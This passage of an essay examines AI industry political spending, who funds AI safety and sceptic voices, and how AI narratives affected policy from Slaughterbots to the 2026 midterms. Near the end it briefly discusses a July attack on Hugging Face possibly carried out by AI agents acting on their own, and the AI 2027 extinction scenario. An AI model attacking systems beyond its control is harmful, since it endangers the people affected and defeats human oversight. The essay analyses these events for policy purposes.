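| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which uses election records. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the other network, announced its own total, which Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the second half of its $40 million after that announcement, so Public First had probably raised more than its rival by the autumn.

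Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Groups on the safety side together spent $19 million by Fortune's (2026) count, more than twice what Leading the Future spent, but Bores lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, said neither company would tell him what to do.

Leading the Future often left its view of AI out of its advertisements. One Texas advertisement was about investing in technology to "defeat China" and didn't mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In New York the network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale supports the network. The network's strategists apparently doubted that voters would respond to a promise that AI was safe. The spending shows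 how much the donors cared about policy, but not that their story about AI persuaded anyone.

Leading the Future can fairly argue that complying with many different state laws is hardest for small companies. It also noted in a statement to Axios that an AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. A single national standard could be a good idea even though the group's largest donors would profit from light regulation.

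#### What Anthropic's donations paid for

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million and barred it from using the money to influence elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group can use other donors' money for elections instead. For example, a group with $20 million from Anthropic and $20 million from other donors could split its spending equally between public education and elections without breaking the rule or changing its plans. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

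Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes a contest that closely follows the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, treats the two sides as one industry in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders before the midterm elections.

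The rival networks may also be closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. According to Michigan Public, Public First Action opposes a federal freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". This implies it might accept a freeze if Congress passed strong enough rules. Much of their dispute may therefore concern what the companies should have to accept in return for a single national law.

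But Anthropic and OpenAI don't control every donor. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on congressional races by October. One donor was an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. An employee with shares in an AI company could lose money by helping to elect candidates who would regulate it, so such a donation is better evidence of sincerity than Anthropic's. Another donor, Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he feared a rich and ruthless industry group would frighten politicians into silence.

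Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the opposing network, partly because of a revolt among the company's staff. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only about 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

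### Who pays for the independent warnings?

Many safety organisations outside the companies depend on a few rich donors. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Zhou reports that its grants for technical work on AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. METR received pledges of about $71 million within six months.

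People who work for these organisations would lose grants, and perhaps their jobs, if donors stopped worrying about AI. Two of the donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021, so a warning could make them richer if it raised the company's value, or poorer if it led to strict limits on AI.

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI specialists working temporarily in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that this network was steering officials' attention towards distant catastrophes and towards licensing rules that would protect the leading companies. Horizon denied telling the specialists which policies to support.

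That December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped to pay for AI specialists in Senate offices through an old and respected scientific association. Congress has few technical experts, so anyone who supplies them free can expect some influence. Neither report proved that a specialist had changed a law for a donor. A reporter would need drafts of a bill from before and after the specialist arrived, and a record of who asked for the changes, to show that.

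Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has spent years tracing these grants. In 2023 she estimated that donors linked to effective altruism had put about half a billion dollars into organisations concerned with existential risk. She argues that a few billionaires largely created what looks like a broad movement. Her research is a good reason not to treat organisations with the same funder as independent voices, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. When nobody can sell a product to fix a danger, research into it usually has to rely on donors. The sums are also small compared with the industry's. Coefficient's total for 2025 was $157 million, which is about what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every four hours.

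Warnings about AI can also create paying customers for safety testing. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for outside evaluators, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. Zhou reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons to find enough danger to justify the testing but not enough to deter those businesses from using AI.

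### Selling scepticism

Critics who call doom a marketing trick also have books and newsletters to sell. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which grew out of a newsletter of the same name. Ed Zitron sells subscriptions to a newsletter that attacks the AI boom as a bubble, and *Wired* reported in 2025 that his public relations firm had also worked for AI companies.

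Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, has had a larger stake. In November 2025 he disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir, and later that month he started a newsletter that cost $379 a year. In September 2026 he dismissed the call for a slowdown as "self-serving", according to Slashdot. He argued that warnings work as hype before a share sale and could hide slowing growth. Anyone who bets against AI companies gains if other investors believe this.

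Newsletter writers can feel pressure to stick to one story about AI even if they have no position in the stock market. Readers who pay to hear that AI is a fraud may cancel if the writer decides that it works. A writer whose readers expect the end of the world faces the same pressure, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also have a book to sell. But Narayanan publicly gave up the argument that extinction stories are a distraction, which makes him more believable where he still agrees with other critics.

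### Does interest separate the camps?

People in every camp have interests at stake, and those interests often don't place them in a single camp. Andreessen pays for campaigns against strict rules while his firm owns part of OpenAI, whose leaders have warned of catastrophe. OpenAI's president and his wife together gave $25 million to one side of the election, and at least one of the company's researchers gave to the other. In a single statement, Anthropic warned of disaster, promised longer lives and appealed to the rivalry with authoritarian states.

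The interests differ greatly in size. Huang's company earned more in an hour than most critics will earn from their books in a lifetime. If we trusted people less when they had more to gain, we would be most suspicious of the chip makers' reassurance and the AI companies' promises, and less suspicious of academics on either side. But that ranking only suggests whose claims to check first. A critic with little to gain can still be wrong, and Huang could be right that some companies exaggerate a danger to sell protection from it.

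A more useful test is whether the teller would lose anything by being wrong. Aschenbrenner's investors lost two-thirds of their money in a month when the market turned against his forecasts, while an author keeps the income from a book whose predictions fail. Even share prices are a poor check on forecasts in the short run, because an investor can sell to believers before anyone learns the truth. They are hardly a check at all on predictions of extinction, because if humanity died out, nobody could collect from those who had bet on its survival.

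## Have stories about future AI redirected government policy?

Companies, donors and campaigners pay to spread their stories about AI partly because they hope governments will act on them. Showing that a story redirected a government takes four pieces of evidence:

1. The story came before the decision.
2. The officials who made the decision knew the story and used it.
3. They decided something different from what they would probably have decided without it.
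4. No other event or pressure explains the difference.

Dates, speeches and interviews can usually settle the first two tests. The third requires a record of what officials were planning before they heard the story. The fourth is the hardest, because alarming stories tend to spread during alarming events. *WarGames* passes the first two tests, since Reagan asked about the film before he signed his directive. It may fail the fourth, because real break-ins also happened that summer.

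A story can also affect policy indirectly, by changing the minds of voters or legislators whom officials have to satisfy. Researchers can use experiments to test whether stories change people's minds.

### Do stories about AI change people's minds?

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction turns Americans against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They published the experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarised it for Good Authority, a politics website. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds,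 and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's views.

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the most devoted fans.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If opinion were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for the difference between two groups of 500 would be about 6 percentage points. A film that changed the minds of 3 percent of voters would matter in a close election, but the experiment would probably not detect the change. The fans' opposition is also weak evidence of the films' influence, because the researchers did not choose who watched them.

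In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the words "killer robots" did not increase opposition, though they seemed to attract news coverage. Arguments about the weapons themselves had more effect. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as necessary. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depend heavily on whether people think the weapons make more mistakes than systems with human operators.

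Fiction can also change opinions that its writers did not set out to change. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, reported three experiments with dystopian fiction such as *The Hunger Games*. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in government.

#### Extinction comes last in a message test

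The Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public care about AI risk, ran a more direct test with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes how they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages at random and picked the most and least compelling, so they judged each message about three times on average.

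Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and even people aged 18 to 24 ranked it only fourth of the six.

This method produces a ranking, so last place does not mean that warnings of extinction have no effect. The study also did not require anyone to sign anything, and it tested only three of the many possible messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want stricter regulation, and the result supports their recommended strategy of talking about jobs and children. But they also believe in the danger of extinction and say that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to rank last.

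They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. These findings predate Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post of September 2026, so warnings of extinction may hold people's attention better now.

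#### Who changes their mind?

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the host, Greg Kestin, raised objections. They surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 percent.

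The change in the median makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so the median could only jump from one range to another. The average estimate rose by 6 points, and 61 percent of people did not change their estimates. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The most useful result is that nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did.

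Two experiments on other subjects found a similar pattern. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own future with help from an AI system, which had some information about their lives and suggested what might happen next. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject.

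Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it shifted policy views by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on satellite security. If views followed a bell curve, the average person who wrote about science funding would be more supportive than about 56 percent of the readers, and the average person who wrote about satellites would be more supportive than about 70 percent.

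The two experiments used different questions to measure policy views, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. But in the first experiment, the effect on policy views was close to zero among people already familiar with science funding. A frightening story about AI may likewise have had more effect on policy in 2023, when the subject was new to most voters and politicians, than it does now.

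#### Emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to test how American state legislative offices responded to stories. They emailed about 7,300 offices. Some received a story, either about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Others received expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

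*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that stories increased this engagement by 34 percent and expert information increased it by 28 percent. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, 134 would have responded to a story and 128 to expert information. The researchers treat the two as equally effective.

The experiment shows that a story can get a legislator's attention on a technical subject. But it measured clicks, which are weak evidence of how a legislator would vote, and neither story was about extinction. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI responded more, which fits the finding that newcomers are easier to influence.

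### "Slaughterbots" and the United Nations

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, released "Slaughterbots", a nearly eight-minute film. In it, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology is nearly here and there is still time to stop it.

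The film drew more than two million views within weeks, and campaigners showed it in Geneva at a meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected that armies could defend people against such small drones, and that no government was mass-producing them to kill civilians. Russell and his colleagues replied that companies were already advertising similar weapons.

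Governments began discussing autonomous weapons before the film "Slaughterbots" came out, so it can't explain why the talks started. They agreed to hold the talks in 2013, and in 2016 they set up the group of experts that was meeting when the film was released. About twenty countries already wanted a ban by then. The film could still have sped up the talks, but they moved slowly afterwards, partly because decisions required consensus, so a few military powers could block a treaty.

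On 21 November 2026 governments finally agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. It is also expanding its own forces. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026) describes plans to unite the Pentagon's drone programmes.

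In the nine years between the film and the agreement, drones became one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine, some of them with software that can steer them to a target when the enemy jams the radio signal. Diplomats in 2026 could therefore imagine a cheap flying weapon that finds its own victim without the help of a film. Crediting "Slaughterbots" would require evidence that a government changed its position soon after the screening and that its officials named the film as a reason.

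### How Britain came to hold a summit on AI safety

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 is a better candidate. On 29 March that year, the British government published a plan for AI that put innovation first and proposed no new law or regulator for the time being. Ten weeks later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

Several people had told the government frightening stories in between. In April Ian Hogarth, an investor with a stake in Anthropic, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Geoffrey Hinton began warning publicly about AI at the start of May. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six days later all three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Sunak responded publicly that the government was looking at it very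 carefully. In June he put Hogarth in charge of a new taskforce with £100 million to spend on AI safety.

The dates fit, officials plainly used the story, and they did something no one would have expected from their March plan. Sunak had other motives for holding a summit. ChatGPT had made AI a subject that every government needed a policy on, and he wanted Britain to have a leading role after it left the European Union. But a summit on AI and jobs, or on investment, would have served those motives too, so the warnings are the best explanation for why the Bletchley summit concentrated on dangers related to extinction.

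Some of those who gave the warnings wanted a slowdown, and they got little. At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test their models, but the arrangement was voluntary, and two years later Britain still had no law on the most capable models.

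The most lasting result is the AI Security Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce and tested Claude Mythos in 2026. The government could set it up quickly on its own authority, as it had the Secret Service Bureau in 1909. The next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused on investment and opportunity, so the story influenced diplomacy for little more than a year.

#### President Biden watches a film

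Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David that summer. In the film, an AI called "the Entity" sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty to worry about.

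Reed's wording suggests that the film was not decisive. The White House had published principles on AI in October 2022, and the vice president had met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. Biden had also seen fake images of himself and heard how software could imitate a person's voice. Much of the order dealt with present harms unlike those posed by the Entity.

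### Can we find the stories in the laws?

Researchers can also look for traces of a story in the text of a policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how manifestos from three groups describe the future, society, science and people's power to change events. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, now led by Soares) represents people who fear extinction, Marc Andreessen represents those who want to speed AI up, and Timnit Gebru's DAIR represents critics of AI's present harms.

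They found that all three treat the future as nearly fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe unless governments build an "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen expects abundance unless regulators get in the way, and DAIR expects injustice to deepen unless communities take control. All three present their own remedy as the only way to change course.

Oldenburg and Papyshev then looked for the same habit of thought in government policies. Biden's order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which assumes that more computing power means more danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance. Trump's order of January 2025 treats AI as a race that America must win. Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that such assumptions leave officials with fewer options, and recommend rules that governments adjust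 as they see what AI systems do.

A resemblance between a manifesto and a law does not show that one influenced the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed a 2025 version of the institute's manifesto, which cannot have affected an order that Biden signed in 2023, although the ideas in it are much older. Officials may also have chosen a threshold based on computing power because it is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do. Oldenburg and Papyshev accept that it is "unclear how exactly" such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Drafts of Biden's order would also help, especially if they showed who proposed the threshold and why.

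Advocates often find it easier to change how officials talk than what they do. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of American federal policy on AI, found that people concerned with ethics drew great attention to AI's social effects, but that the government mostly added their concerns to a traditional strategy of economic growth and international competition.

### What the vice president took from "AI 2027"

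In May 2025, a month after the scenario "AI 2027" came out, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read it. Few scenarios have reached such a powerful reader. Yoshua Bengio recommended "AI 2027", while critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus called it closer to fiction than to science.

Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. In the scenario's ending where humanity dies, American leaders press on for the same reason, with China only a few months behind. The authors meant this as a warning, but a reader who already believed in the race could take it as a realistic description of why nobody can stop.

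The third test is easier to apply to Vance because his views before he read "AI 2027" are on record. In February 2025 he told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In July, after he had read "AI 2027", the administration published "Winning the Race", a plan that kept policy in the same main direction by promising to remove regulations and build data centres faster. The plan also included research on controlling AI systems and government tests of the most capable models for threats to national security. Kokotajlo would have welcomed those measures, but companies and officials had been asking for similar ones since 2023.

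Trippenbach and colleagues also think the public finds the later chapters of scenarios like "AI 2027" unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth. They did not test this on readers of the scenario. Vance is a partial counterexample, since he took the scenario seriously but still did not support what its authors wanted.

### Trump answers the companies

The warnings of September 2026 were a harder test for the American government, because this time they came from the heads of companies it was counting on to beat China. President Trump had already dismissed fears of extinction on Thursday 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. Reporters asked him about it that Sunday at his golf resort in Ireland. He said that "we can put guardrails", but also that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called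 for it*).

By Monday, Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

Vance was suspicious for the same reason. In a video clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted that day, Vance says it feels "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies are begging for regulation, and compares their request to a Trojan horse. But IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on measures that would deal with the risks and keep America ahead of China.

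The accusation that warnings serve the companies had now become a reason for the government to refuse the companies' requests. It spread among Trump's allies before he took it up. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the week before that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open models. This story also fails the third test, because Trump would probably have rejected a slowdown even if nobody had questioned Amodei's motives. As Basu points out, Trump had wanted to speed AI up from the start. The accusation mainly gave him a way to explain the rejection.

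#### From "hoax" to a task force

Three weeks later the administration seemed to change its tone. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But in a speech on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

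The change is smaller than it looks. In Ireland, the day before he called the danger a hoax, Trump had already allowed for guardrails. Before the September warnings, his government had also set up a voluntary system for sharing new models, in June, and temporarily banned Anthropic's models. The task force may have continued that work. A president can easily create a task force, and this one's name doesn't show whether Trump wanted it to prevent superintelligence or to achieve it first.

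If his position did soften, the companies' warnings are only one possible cause. Another is the July attack on Hugging Face, a real event that officials could see as a security problem without having read anything about superintelligence. Amodei gave the attack as one of his reasons for slowing down, so the effect of his essay may also be partly due to the attack.

California is a clearer example of a government responding to the event. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Such a lawsuit needs a specific victim and date, so it could not be based on a forecast of extinction.

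Still, decades of stories about machines escaping human control probably helped people see the July attack as an early sign of something worse. Hackers break into companies every week without causing a national argument about the future of humanity, and someone who had never heard those stories might have seen the attack as a badly designed test. Researchers could measure this effect by describing the same break-in to two groups of officials, telling one that AI agents did it on their own and the other that human criminals did, and asking both what the government should do. They could also vary whether people first read a warning about superintelligence.

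Trump's government will have better evidence in its files. If the papers that set up the task force discuss the July attack but don't mention Amodei or extinction, the attack is the more likely cause. If officials drafted the plan before July, neither Amodei nor the attack prompted it.

### The midterm elections

Trump also had an election to consider. By September AI had become a political problem for him, and ABC News reported that he was frustrated by opposition to data centres. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

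Two accounts of the midterm results differ in how much weight they give AI. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned, and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but still considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, partly because the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups that favour safety did well.

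The two accounts can be reconciled, because an issue can matter a great deal to politicians without deciding many people's votes. Voters have punished the president's party in nearly every midterm election since the Second World War, so the Democrats would probably have gained seats even if AI had not been an issue. Law firms and AI policy newsletters also have readers who want to hear that AI policy is about to become important.

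The issues that candidates chose are better evidence about the influence of stories. According to WilmerHale, they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Jobs and children were the themes that had done best in the Seismic Foundation's test a year earlier. Candidates pay for their own polling, and after two months of headlines about extinction, they apparently still thought voters cared more about work and family than about extinction.

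Members of Congress elected on other concerns about AI could pass rules that people worried about extinction also want. For example, a member who won a seat by promising to protect children from chatbots may vote for outside testing of AI models that serves both purposes. But the new members do not take their seats until January 2027, and Trump can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so unless Trump changed his mind, even a bill with strong Democratic support would need many Republican votes.
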